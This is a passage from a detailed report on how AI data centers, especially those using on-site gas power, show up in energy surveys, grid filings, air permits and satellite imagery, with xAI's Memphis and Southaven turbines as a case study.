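The definition of a data center could still require some tenants to file. It covers separate buildings and clearly marked parts of buildings that house servers, along with their power and cooling equipment. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling also counts as a facility, 商傳媒 reports. A company that leases one hall and runs its own servers there might therefore have to file for that hall. At Abilene, though, EIA might receive one filing for the whole campus from the company that operates the buildings. Oracle's name might not appear in it, and OpenAI's probably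 wouldn't.

The public wouldn't see either name. EIA plans to publish national statistics, and it normally withholds any figure that would reveal an individual company's answer. That could include even state totals. If one campus used most of the data center electricity in a small state, the state's total would nearly reveal that campus's consumption.

National totals could still provide a rough check on how much computing is missing from the list. Current estimates of those totals come from models. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects that data centers will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8% of American electricity (range 9.5 to 15.3%). The projection is based on expected shipments of computing equipment and estimates of how much power each device and its cooling will use.

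Estimates based on server shipments can include data centers that companies leave off a survey, because the servers inside still had to come from a manufacturer. If EIA's total for a given year fell far below a shipment-based estimate for the same year, data centers that EIA hadn't found might account for some of the difference. Much of it could also come from server rooms below 1 MW or from errors in the shipment model. The comparison might suggest that a large amount of capacity was missing from the survey, but it wouldn't show where that capacity was.

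### Proposals to collect more

Besides annual consumption, the senators had asked for data including hourly and peak demand, electricity prices, deposits, and the energy that AI servers use compared with ordinary cloud servers. The server comparison would help to separate AI sites from ordinary cloud data centers.

*Information is Power* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, calls on Congress to require separate figures for training and for serving users. Data center operators can't always provide these. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents but may not know what the customer does with them, so it would have to ask the customer or guess from patterns of use.

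Neither proposal would name the companies behind the computing. A House bill from Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat, would come closer by having EIA collect and publish the ownership, energy use and water use of existing and proposed data centers (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*). Companies would also have to report whether a site's owners had signed nondisclosure agreements with public officials. Fines could reach $1 million a day for missing or misleading reports.

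Vindman's bill, introduced in late October 2026, would let residents look up a project before construction and see who owned it, though the owner may be only a landlord and not the company using the computers. The November proposal would use EIA very differently, collecting answers only for statistics, so they couldn't appear in a public register. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

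### The European Union's register

The European Union already has a mandatory scheme under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive. It covers data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, which is half of EIA's proposed threshold and enough to run about 330 H100s. Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt, so the scheme could exclude a military AI project.

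A 2024 regulation sets out what data center operators must send to a European database, starting in September 2024 and then every May. They identify the data center, its owner, its operator and its location, and report the power of the installed equipment, total electricity consumption, the share that the computing equipment uses, water use and reused heat. They also report server and storage capacity, and the data traffic in and out of the site.

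The register covers much of what an investigator would want to know. Consumption figures show how busy a site is, and traffic could indicate its use, because a data center serving millions of people usually sends out more data than one training a model. The register also names the owner and operator. The rules don't require a list of tenants, however, so a company renting chips in someone else's building may not appear in it.

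In the first round, only about a third of the data centers that should have reported did so. Member countries are responsible for enforcement and set their own penalties.

The public gets totals for each country and for the EU as a whole. The 2024 regulation requires the European Commission and national governments to keep all information about individual data centers confidential. Industry groups had argued during the drafting that site-level figures would reveal commercially sensitive information. The directive appears more open than the regulation, since it requires owners and operators to publish the information except where the law protects business secrets.

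Critics object to treating everything as secret. A company may have a fair case for hiding its server capacity from competitors, but a weaker one for hiding how much water it takes from a local river. The EU is also a party to the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information, with exceptions that authorities are supposed to interpret narrowly. A journalist could cite the treaty to challenge a refusal and might obtain a site's water or energy figures. The treaty would help much less in finding out whose models run there, because a customer's name does not readily count as environmental information.

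## How on-site power takes data centers outside these rules

Most of the grid rules for data centers apply once someone asks to connect a site to the grid or to share a power plant's connection. A data center that makes its own electricity may never do either. Of the rules so far, only EIA's proposed survey would clearly still cover it.

People in the industry often call any on-site supply "behind-the-meter". The term covers four arrangements, and the grid operator learns much more from some than from others.

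| Arrangement | What triggers a grid filing | Whether it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Off-grid site | A request to connect | No |
| Temporary on-site power before a grid connection | A request to connect | Usually, but perhaps after the chips are running |
| Large on-site plant with a small grid connection | A request to connect | Yes, but perhaps only for the small connection |
| Co-location with an existing plant | In Texas, an application to share the plant's connection | Yes, if the plant and the data center meet the law's criteria |

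### Off-grid sites

An off-grid data center gets all its power from generators beside it or on a nearby site linked by private lines, according to *Off-Grid Data Centers*, a report from Troutman, a law firm that advises energy companies.

Section 37.0561, the main Texas provision on large loads, doesn't cover off-grid data centers. It applies only to customers "requesting a new or expanded interconnection", and their developers don't request one. An off-grid developer therefore pays no study fee and doesn't have to prove that it controls the land, and the utility has no file on the project for ERCOT to review. Lowering the 75 MW threshold wouldn't change this. The governor's 2026 audit also left these sites out.

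Staying off the grid permanently is difficult, though. Peter Perri III of Jupiter Island Capital, which invests in data centers, told Troutman that operators want power 99.999% of the time, while a gas or coal plant alone is about 90% reliable. The first figure allows about five minutes without power a year, and the second about 36 days. Developers can buy spare generators to make up the difference, and some have considered a limited grid connection for emergencies, which would require them to file a request.

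### On-site power first, grid later

Many developers want their own generators mainly to start sooner. Haynes Strader of Skybox Datacenters, which is developing Texas campuses of up to 600 MW each, told Troutman that the company's newer projects would run primarily on behind-the-meter power, "with a hope to eventually interconnect to the grid". Perri also expects operators to want a grid connection in the long run.

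How much the utility knows in the meantime depends on when the developer applies for a connection. If the developer applies at the outset and runs on gas while it waits, the utility learns the site's location, size and customer of record as usual. But it has no meter readings, so a site already full of working chips may look unbuilt in the queue. If the developer builds first and applies later, the utility's records begin only with the application.

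*Bypassing the Grid*, an analysis by Cleanview, a company that tracks data centers and power projects, says a grid connection can now take up to seven years. Gas engines, smaller turbines and fuel cells typically start running within 18 to 24 months, according to an Enverus estimate in *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (Haubert, 2026). At those speeds, the imaginary 300 MW data center could operate for five years before its grid connection was ready. If it were full of H100s, it could perform about 5 × 10^26 operations in its first 90 days, roughly the number used to train Grok 4.

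A site can also start off the grid and still be easy to identify. Walton (2026) reports in *Texas PUC approves El Paso Electric’s $500M gas plant to serve Meta* that on December 3, 2026, the PUCT approved a $500 million gas plant that El Paso Electric will build for a Meta data center. The plant is due to start in 2027 without a grid connection and could be connected later. Meta's name is public because a regulated utility needed approval for the plant. A company that builds a plant for its own use doesn't normally need that approval. El Paso is also outside the ERCOT region, so section 37.0561 wouldn't apply to the data center even if it connected to the grid.

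### A 1 GW campus that asks for 50 MW

Suppose a Texas campus uses 1 GW, generates 950 MW itself and asks the utility for the remaining 50 MW. Its developer has requested an interconnection, so whether the rules cover the campus depends on whether the 75 MW threshold applies to the full 1 GW or only to the 50 MW request.

The statute supports either reading. Subsection (c) applies the standards where "the total load at a single site" would exceed the threshold, which suggests counting the full 1 GW. Foley & Lardner also describe the test as total demand at one site. But subsection (a) describes a large load customer as one requesting "an interconnection that exceeds the demand threshold", and this interconnection is for only 50 MW.

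The purpose of the threshold also favors the narrower reading, at least for some sites. The PUCT has to base the threshold on the size of loads that significantly affect transmission needs. If equipment at the campus prevents it from ever drawing more than 50 MW, the campus needs about as much transmission as any other 50 MW customer. If nothing limits its draw, a failure at the on-site plant could put up to 950 MW more on the local lines, and ERCOT would have good reason to study the whole campus.

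The PUCT's March 2026 draft seems to have taken the narrower view. Greenberg Traurig says it covered new connections of at least 75 MW, which would have excluded this one. The main changes DiGangi reports in the final rule concern fees and deadlines for starting up. If the PUCT kept the draft's wording on coverage, a 1 GW campus could connect without counting as a large load.

The answer affects whether ERCOT finds out how big the site is. Large loads must report their backup generators, and the law's definition doesn't limit these to emergency use. A 950 MW plant that ran all year would therefore count as a backup generator if it couldn't export power to the grid, and ERCOT would get its details. Without those details, an analyst with access to the file might estimate that a campus that could run 556,000 H100s had only 28,000.

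ERCOT's one-time audit could reveal the difference at a campus that wasn't yet running, because ERCOT used it to ask even 50 MW projects about on-site generation. Selling surplus power could also reveal the plant, because its owner would have to join ERCOT's public queue of generators.

### Section 39.169 and co-location with existing plants

Texas has a separate rule for data centers that share a connection with an existing power plant, because they can use electricity that other customers relied on. Section 39.169 of the Utilities Code covers net metering arrangements, in which the grid connection carries only the difference between what the plant produces and what the data center uses. If a 500 MW plant supplied a 300 MW data center this way, the grid would receive at most 200 MW.

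The section applies only if the plant was operating and registered with ERCOT as a stand-alone generator on September 1, 2025, and the data center is a new large load under section 37.0561. There are two exceptions:

- The plant's registration already included a large customer on the same site when the plant started up, even if that customer began using power later.
- The data center's parent company already owned a majority of the plant on January 1, 2025.

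The PUCT set out the procedure in rule 25.205, which it explained in an April 2026 order in the Texas Register (2026).

1. **Notice and application.** The plant's owner must notify ERCOT before the arrangement begins. The plant and the data center apply to the PUCT together, with testimony and a completed study of the data center's connection.
2. **ERCOT's study.** ERCOT has 120 days to study how the arrangement would affect the grid, including the loss of the plant's output. The 120 days begin once ERCOT has all the information it requires, and it must announce the start date in the case file within seven days.
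3. **Objections.** The utilities involved have ten days after ERCOT files its results to object.
4. **The decision.** The PUCT has 60 days from receiving the results to approve the arrangement, reject it or impose conditions. If it misses the deadline, the arrangement counts as approved.

The PUCT can't let a dispatchable plant, one that operators can turn up or down on demand, become unavailable in an emergency. When ERCOT expects an emergency, the plant must be able to supply the grid with at least as much dispatchable capacity as it could before it began supplying the data center. According to the Texas Register, this means first cutting off the plant's supply to the data center.

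Outsiders can check which plants the rule covers, because ERCOT filed a public list of them on September 19, 2025. But the list is fixed, so it will cover a shrinking share of the state's generation as companies build new plants. The Texas Public Power Association, which represents city-owned utilities, asked the PUCT to review every net metering arrangement regardless of the plant's age, but the PUCT declined.

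CenterPoint, the Houston utility, pointed out another gap: a data center could connect to a power plant's private network without asking the local utility for a connection. The PUCT responded by making the data center complete the studies required by ERCOT's rules, no matter who carries them out.

Some companies also wanted the rule to cover off-grid sites in more detail. The developer EdgeConneX argued that a fully isolated arrangement shouldn't count as "interconnecting". But the PUCT's definition of an interconnecting utility includes the utility with the right to serve the data center's area. That utility could probably still take part in a case about an existing plant, even if the data center would take no power from the utility.

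### What a co-location case makes public

The PUCT must post its decision on each arrangement online, minus confidential details. The case file can contain more, because the applicants' testimony must include the information they gave ERCOT for its study. PUCT case files are normally public, apart from confidential material. If the PUCT misses its deadline, there may be no decision to post, but the application would still be on file.

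A data center beside an existing power plant can leave a fuller public record than one that takes the same amount of power from the grid, because Texas law keeps ordinary customers' details at ERCOT confidential. Neighbors can read the case file, but the law allows only the applicants, the PUCT, ERCOT and the utilities involved to be parties to the case.

An early case reveals a data center's size and two of the companies behind it. On July 23, 2026, the PUCT approved a 260 MW AI data center beside a 265.5 MW wind farm, according to Utility Dive. Crusoe is the developer, and a company called Ensign plans to operate the site, though Ensign may not be the end user of the compute.

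It was the second data center planned for the wind farm, and together they would use about 525 MW. Perri puts the average output of wind and solar at 35% of capacity at best, or about 93 MW for this wind farm. That is less than a fifth of what the two data centers could use, so they would still depend on the grid for most of their electricity.

Crusoe and Ensign argued that forcing the whole site offline in an emergency was disproportionate, because its demand exceeded the wind farm's capacity. The PUCT disagreed and ordered the new data center to be able to cut its full load within 30 minutes. Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, thinks this kind of project now needs enough backup power to run without the grid for a meaningful period, though he called that an "untested assumption."

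A trade group for power companies and the gas producer BKV warned that these terms could discourage co-location. If they are right, some developers may build new plants or stay off the grid instead, and the PUCT would receive less information about them. The pending application from Amazon and the power company Vistra for a data center campus at the Comanche Peak nuclear plant may be a better test, and it has already linked Amazon's name to the site.

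Co-location leaves a record in PJM too, through the transmission service that someone must take for the data center.

### How much capacity is involved

Cleanview identified 46 American data centers, with a combined planned capacity of 56 GW, whose developers intend to build their own power plants. That is about 30% of the planned US data center capacity it knows of. Cleanview searched for equipment deals and permits because press releases show only what developers say they will build, and it found specific deals for about two-thirds of the projects. Gas accounts for 23 GW, or roughly 75%, of the generating equipment it could identify, although most of the press releases it found also mentioned renewables.

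These data centers average 1.2 GW each, so lowering a threshold from 75 to 50 MW would do little to bring them under the grid rules. Whether they request a connection, and for how many megawatts, matters much more.

The 56 GW figure is for planned capacity. Developers announced about 50 GW of it in 2025, and even the faster kinds of power plant usually take at least 18 months to build, so little of that could have been running on permanent generators by the end of the year. Mobile generators can be installed sooner, as xAI did in Memphis. Cleanview says that many projects are already under construction, but its public summary doesn't give a total for operating sites.

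Cleanview expects much of the capacity to start up soon, but some manufacturers quote waits of five to seven years for turbines, and some of the projects may be as speculative as many grid requests. One developer that couldn't find enough conventional turbines placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generation product. The size of the order shows that the developer is serious, but the equipment may still arrive late.

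Haubert reports that Enverus forecasts on-site power will serve 22.5 GW of data center demand added between 2026 and 2030, or about 36% of all new American data center capacity in those years. That is more than the combined 19.6 GW capacity of the AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks worldwide, though some of the new sites won't run AI.

The two companies' percentages are similar, but they apply to different totals. Cleanview's figures imply that developers have planned about 187 GW of data centers, while Enverus's imply that about 63 GW will be added by 2030. Enverus evidently expects much of the announced capacity to be added after 2030 or not at all.

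Enverus expects on-site plants to serve 5 GW of new industrial demand in the ERCOT region, including some factories. That is more than the 3.9 GW that all approved large loads there were drawing in March 2026. For PJM, the figure is 7.5 GW.

The size of an on-site plant only roughly indicates the size of the data center, because the plant needs spare capacity. Enverus estimates that a site with gas engines or fuel cells may need generating capacity of only 1.1 times its demand, compared with about 1.5 times for large turbine plants. At those ratios, 450 MW of generators could serve a data center of about 410 MW with engines or fuel cells, or about 300 MW with large turbines.

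Neither company's public summary shows how many of these sites will later seek a grid connection, though Strader's and Perri's comments suggest that many will. Utility records for those sites may only be delayed, but a site that stays off the grid permanently will never have any.

### Laws on off-grid supply

Some states have made it easier for a private company to supply a data center directly. The Utah Code's *Large-Scale Electric Service Requirements* lets companies other than regulated utilities supply large customers under private contracts. Its procedures for requesting power from a utility cover new service expected to reach at least 100 MW within five years. A private supplier has to register with the state commission, so Utah should have a record of the supplier even when the utility has no record of the customer, though the registration may not identify the data center's tenant.

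New Hampshire passed a law in 2025 that exempts off-grid electricity providers from regulation as public utilities. In Congress, Senator Tom Cotton's DATA Act of 2026 would exempt fully off-grid suppliers from much federal electricity regulation.

Texas considered making on-site power more expensive. According to the Texas Legislature, Senate Bill 6 as introduced would have set minimum transmission charges for retail customers served behind the meter, based on a percentage of the peak demand in their service agreements. The final law omitted these minimum charges and required the PUCT to review how it divides transmission costs among customers and to amend its rules by the end of 2026.

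The charge was meant for customers that rarely use the grid but want it available when their own plant fails. The utility may have to build for 50 MW even if the campus draws that much for only a few days a year. If the campus pays mainly for what it uses, other customers may cover part of the cost. A fully off-grid site doesn't raise this problem, and it wouldn't have paid the proposed charge because it has no service agreement with a utility.

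### Speed, bills and oversight

The strongest commercial argument for on-site power is speed. Cleanview estimates that an AI data center can earn as much as $10 to 12 billion per gigawatt, so starting a few years early can easily justify generators that are inefficient and expensive to run.

Another argument for off-grid data centers, made by Troutman, is that they don't put pressure on the wider power system or compete with existing customers for transmission capacity. This is most convincing when the data center pays for everything. Walton reports that the PUCT required Meta to cover all the costs of the gas plant in El Paso, although regulators still called on state lawmakers to address the cost issue. But off-grid developers also compete with utilities for turbines, transformers and skilled workers, which could make new power plants more expensive for everyone.

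Less regulation is part of the appeal of on-site power. Maura Yates, chief executive of the electricity company Mothership Energy, told Troutman that large, sophisticated companies can afford to investigate a process with "less regulatory intervention". These companies are also the most able to build frontier-scale sites, so the projects that drop out of the grid's records could be among the most important for tracking AI.

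Grid regulators have little reason of their own to pursue a site that never uses the grid. Texas asks large loads about their generators and finances so that it can prepare for grid emergencies and make sure new lines are paid for, and neither reason applies off the grid. Requiring an off-grid site to disclose its size and owner would need another justification, such as the site's effects on air and water or the computing it can do. A legislature could include that requirement in a law that makes off-grid supply easier, much as Utah requires private suppliers to register.

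## Records that on-site power plants leave

A developer who never requests a grid connection for a data center still needs generators, fuel and usually an air permit, all of which can leave records. In Southaven, Mississippi, outsiders used such records and satellite images to count 59 gas turbines powering an xAI data center that took no electricity from its local utility. They were helped by environmental lawyers, aerial photographers and the owner's habit of making public announcements. Most off-grid sites will not offer that help.

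| Record | Threshold | Who it names | Delay before it is public | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air permit | Tons of pollution a year, often 250 for a federal permit; states cover smaller plants | Applicant, often a project company | Months after the application | Exemptions for temporary or mobile turbines |
| Form EIA-860 | 1 MW of generators | Plant operator and owners | About two months for the monthly list | Plants with no grid connection |
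| Interstate pipeline customer list | Any firm contract | Company that ships the gas | Up to three months | Gas that stays within Texas |
| Company reports | Deals that matter to investors | Supplier or buyer, not always both | Usually up to a few months | Private companies |
| Building permit | Set locally | Owner or contractor | Days to months | Places that require none |
| Satellite or thermal image | Large enough to see | Nobody | Days to weeks | Who uses the chips |

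### Air permits

Burning gas produces nitrogen oxides, which form smog, so a large power plant needs a permit under the federal Clean Air Act before construction. The threshold is measured in tons of pollution rather than megawatts, and for turbines like those in Southaven it is 250 tons a year of any one regulated pollutant, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that began the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI. Mississippi also requires permits for smaller sources unless a specific exemption applies.

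The capacity at which a plant reaches the threshold depends on its pollution controls. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) estimates that 27 of the Southaven turbines, with a combined capacity of 495 MW, could emit 1,733 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. At that rate, a 71 MW plant would reach the threshold. xAI's planned permanent plant there would emit about 425 tons a year from 1.2 GW, so a plant with the same emission rate could reach about 700 MW before its nitrogen oxides required a federal permit.

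Developers can also design a plant to stay just below a limit. xAI's affiliate CTC Property LLC estimated that 15 turbines at xAI's first Memphis plant would emit 9.5 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026). At 10 tons, the plant would have counted as a major source of hazardous pollution.

Air permit files often contain blueprints, addresses, owners' names and the number of planned buildings as well as emissions data, according to Epoch AI. Data centers on the grid usually need air permits too, for their backup diesel generators. The combined capacity of those generators often matches the site's peak demand, but Epoch AI warns that it increasingly falls well short of that at the largest AI sites.

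### EIA's power plant form

Form EIA-860 is the U.S. Energy Information Administration's mandatory survey of American power plants. It covers existing and planned plants with at least 1 MW of generating capacity and collects their location, operator, owners and fuel. Most of this information is public.

Under its standing instructions, the form covers only plants whose generators, or the facility that houses them, are connected to the grid and can draw power from it or deliver power to it. A fully off-grid plant therefore doesn't have to file, whatever its size, but the 1 GW campus that takes only 50 MW from the grid has to file and list all its generators. An outsider could learn more about that kind of site from EIA's public spreadsheet than from the utility's confidential file.

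### Gas pipelines

Federal rules require interstate gas pipelines to post a list of their firm customers every quarter. Each entry gives the customer's legal name, contract dates, delivery points and maximum daily quantity of gas. An analyst can convert that quantity into megawatts. A typical small turbine burns about 10 million British thermal units (Btu) per megawatt-hour, so running 300 MW all day would take about 72,000 million Btu. But the listed customer may be a gas marketer or a local gas utility, in which case the data center's name won't appear.

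Texas has no real equivalent to FERC's customer reports for gas that stays within the state. Its intrastate pipelines report customers to FERC only for interstate service. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates these pipelines, collects their rates and contracts, but companies can keep customers' names confidential. The commission also issues permits to operate pipelines and publishes a map of them. A new spur that ends on empty ranchland would be a useful clue to a planned power plant, although the map would name only the pipeline's operator.

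### Equipment orders and building permits

A publicly traded turbine supplier has to tell investors about large contracts, so its reports can reveal a data center whose owner reports nothing. According to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, xAI accounts for about 1,140 MW, or 67%, of the order book of Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a turbine rental company. But suppliers don't always have to name their customers, and orders rarely specify the site.

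xAI was private until SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, acquired it in February 2026. SpaceX then filed an S-1, the document a company submits before selling shares to the public. It disclosed a roughly $2 billion purchase of mobile turbines, another $925 million of turbine orders through 2029, and a contract to supply computing to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Neither an air permit nor a utility account would normally show that last item.

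Building permits vary much more from place to place. Some local governments put them online, while most Texas counties issue no general building permits outside city limits. A Texas accessibility law partly fills this gap by requiring commercial projects costing at least $50,000 to register with the state's licensing department, whose public database lists each project's address, owner, cost and floor area. This requirement applies however the building gets its power, but the project's description can be vague and the listed owner can be a shell company.

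### xAI's turbines in Memphis

xAI announced its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, in June 2024 and put it in a former Electrolux appliance factory. The site had only 8 MW of grid power that July, according to Glenn K. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputers. Its substation could deliver up to 50 MW, and xAI had asked for 150 MW in total. Cleanview reports that mobile gas generators arrived in June and that the first chips were running by September.

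The county health department said the turbines didn't need a permit because they were temporary, The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* reported in August 2024. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that county officials maintained this position despite longstanding federal policy requiring permits for such turbines.

In January 2025 xAI's affiliate applied to run 15 turbines. That March, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, arranged a flight over the site and photographed 35. Memphis Mayor Paul Young said xAI had told him that only 15 were operating. The photographs could not rule this out, since the other 20 might have been in storage. Days later the group flew over again with a thermal camera. Its article *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* reports that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving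 off significant heat.

The county granted xAI a permit for 15 turbines on July 2, 2025. The company welcomed the decision, but the NAACP and other groups appealed it. Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* reports that images showed 24 turbines on site at the time. The permit required xAI to keep new records, so residents would no longer have to rely on occasional thermal flights. By May 2026, Cleanview could see only 12 turbines there, and it believes the site now has 300 MW of grid power.

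### The move to Southaven

The second data center, Colossus 2, is also in Memphis, but its turbines are about a mile away in Mississippi. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies chips and data centers, noticed that a picture of the building showed no substation or turbines, and traced the power to a former Duke Energy plant across the state line.

MZX Tech LLC bought that plant in July 2025. The company has the same Palo Alto notice address as xAI, and the person authorized to sign its air permit documents is an xAI vice president.

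On July 25 xAI told Mississippi's environmental regulator that it planned to bring in portable turbines before it had an air permit. Four days later the regulator replied in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines were exempt. It considered them mobile because each would stay on a trailer, and temporary because each would remain for less than 12 months. It also urged xAI to keep emissions down. The first three turbines arrived on August 1.

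xAI's consultant then kept the regulator informed by email as the plan grew from 16 turbines to 27. The consultant reported pollution controls on the smaller turbines and water injection, a simpler measure, on the larger ones. But neither the company nor the regulator announced the plant to the public, according to the NAACP, which obtained the emails through public records requests.

The table combines the counts for both sites. The Southaven figures come from the NAACP's court papers, Cleanview, and Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

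| Date | Site | Turbines with a permit | Turbines counted | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Memphis | 0 | 35, at least 33 running | Aerial and thermal images |
| July 2025 | Memphis | 15 | 24 | Images |
| October 2025 | Southaven | 0 | 18, at least 9 running | Aerial and thermal images |
| January 2026 | Southaven | 0 | 27 | Aerial images and emails |
| April 2026 | Southaven | 0 | 33 | Satellite image |
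| May 2026 | Southaven | 0 | 59 | Satellite image |
| June 2026 | Southaven | 0 | 57 | Court filings |

Cleanview's May count of turbines was within two of the number in court filings a month later. The earlier count of 33 may have been less accurate, because the regulator later confirmed 46, though some turbines could have arrived in between. Thermal images can also understate how much a plant runs. The October flight showed that at least half of the turbines were hot, but five days later the consultant wrote in an email that nearly all of them were operating.

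In March 2026, Mississippi issued an air permit for 41 permanent turbines that xAI had yet to install. The company had applied in August 2025, and the public first saw a draft in January 2026, more than five months after the first trailers arrived. Someone who relied on air permits would have missed the plant that was already running.

### The lawsuits

The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech in April 2026 and asked the court in May to stop the turbines. The NAACP argues that federal rules treat a turbine as stationary if it doesn't propel itself while working, even when it sits on a vehicle. According to Greenberg Traurig, the plaintiffs say each machine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about as long as two semi-trailers.

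xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. In June it asked the court to dismiss the case, on the grounds that the turbines were mobile sources under Mississippi's rules. It also warned that a sudden loss of power would largely shut down its chatbot, Grok, according to MLex's *X Corp. moves to dismiss US case over gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026).

The Justice Department also sought to have the case dismissed, with a supporting declaration from the Pentagon. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, cited "vital state and national interests." Judge Debra Brown refused the government's request on October 19. Moltzen (2026) reports in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that by October 24 the department had filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the lawsuit.

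On October 30 Brown rejected xAI's motion too. According to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026), she found that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view that the turbines were exempt, but that the court didn't have to follow that view. In her reading, the turbines are not mobile sources, but she did not decide whether xAI had broken the law. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the company has also asked a federal appeals court for a pause. If xAI loses, penalties could reach $124,426 a day for each violation. Southaven residents have brought a separate proposed class action over the noise, and xAI has asked the court to dismiss several of their claims.

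### What the utility knew

Memphis Light, Gas and Water, a city-owned utility, published an update on its dealings with xAI in May 2025. A private utility might have disclosed nothing, so utility records are unusually useful in this case.

| | Utility information | Other records |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1's power | 150 MW supplied in May 2025 and another 150 MW requested | Up to 35 turbines, and large batteries |
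| Colossus 2's power | Talks about 260 MW to 1.1 GW, with no final request | About 1.3 GW of turbines by May 2026 |
| Companies | xAI | MZX Tech as owner of the power plant; Anthropic and Cursor as users of the chips |
| Computing | None | Chip numbers from Musk and SpaceX |

The update gave outsiders an early hint of how big Colossus 2 might become, but not of when it would start up, because xAI went ahead without the utility's power.

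Images and turbine counts also helped check the company's claims. On January 17, 2026, Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world." The 27 turbines then in Southaven could generate only about half a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the computing equipment running in January at 239 MW and estimates that it reached 946 MW in June.

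The SpaceX filing supports the lower estimate. It describes a first group of about 110,000 processors using roughly 210 MW. Epoch AI matches this group to a satellite image from October 2025. Investors got the official figures at least six months after that image was taken.

### Federal changes to permits

On January 15, 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued new standards for gas turbines. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by lawyers for the NAACP, says the agency ruled that turbines like xAI's need permits before they can run. The standards set looser emission limits for turbines that stay in one place for up to 24 months.

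If states followed the EPA's position on permits, developers of temporary plants would have to apply before the trailers arrived, and neighbors could get some notice. Mississippi regulators did not enforce that position, according to the MacArthur Foundation, which funds Floodlight's reporting. Floodlight's drone footage showed unpermitted turbines running in Southaven nearly two weeks later. EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin has since backed the Justice Department's attempt to end the NAACP's case, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA Joins DOJ’s Legal Defense of Musk’s xAI*.

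In September 2025 the EPA told an Arizona air agency that construction could begin on the parts of a chip factory that don't emit pollution before the factory had its air permit. The EPA said it would write this approach into its rules. A data center developer could then put up the halls while the permit for the turbines was still pending. The permit would still disclose the power plant, but satellite images might reveal the site first.

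### How Epoch AI estimates a site's power

Epoch AI can sometimes find a site when it knows only the county. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images of the county and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

Cooling units, a row of backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. The data center's power can be estimated from its cooling, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat.

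1. Identify the type of cooling unit and measure features such as the number and diameter of its fans.
2. Estimate the capacity of one unit from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products.
3. Multiply by the number of units, then divide by an overhead for heat from lighting and power supplies. This gives the power of the computing equipment.
4. Multiply by the site's peak power usage effectiveness to get total power.

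At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

Most checks are less exact. Where Epoch AI had another estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's results were 77% to 118% of that estimate. This range makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the researchers had adjusted the model using the same data. Product specifications suggest that errors could reach a factor of two.

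Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a worse error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for the building. Comparing several independent sources helps catch such errors. For each building at Stargate in Abilene, six sources gave estimates between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

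### Sites that open records would miss

Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025 with 13 sites that held about 15% of the world's AI computing. A year later, the database covered 46%, so a small team can evidently find a lot with public records. The rest may be missing for reasons other than secrecy. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, so it could miss an older data center that replaced its servers with AI chips, even one that is well known locally.

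Reused buildings are harder to spot from above because there is no freshly cleared land. xAI has used a factory and two warehouses, but its sites were large enough to identify from the equipment outside, including 121 chillers at Colossus 2 by September 2025. Amazon's standard data centers, however, can hold tens of thousands of its AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside, and Epoch AI's model doesn't yet work for them.

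If the imaginary 300 MW data center in Texas ran entirely on its own gas turbines, outsiders would have a good chance of finding it. It would need a large cleared site, a gas pipeline and rows of cooling units, and probably an air permit and a state construction registration. Outsiders might be able to identify the developer from these records within months, but probably not a tenant.

A 10 MW site in an old factory would be far harder to find, even though it could train a model covered by California's law if it used the newest chips. Even at the emission rate of the Southaven turbines, its generators would produce about 35 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, well below the federal threshold. If it stayed off the grid, it wouldn't have to file Form EIA-860. Its turbine order would be too small for most suppliers to mention, and a few chillers on the roof would look normal for a factory. A developer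 could spread 300 MW over 30 such buildings, though this would be considerably more expensive and inconvenient. An analyst who found one of them would have little reason to suspect that the others existed.
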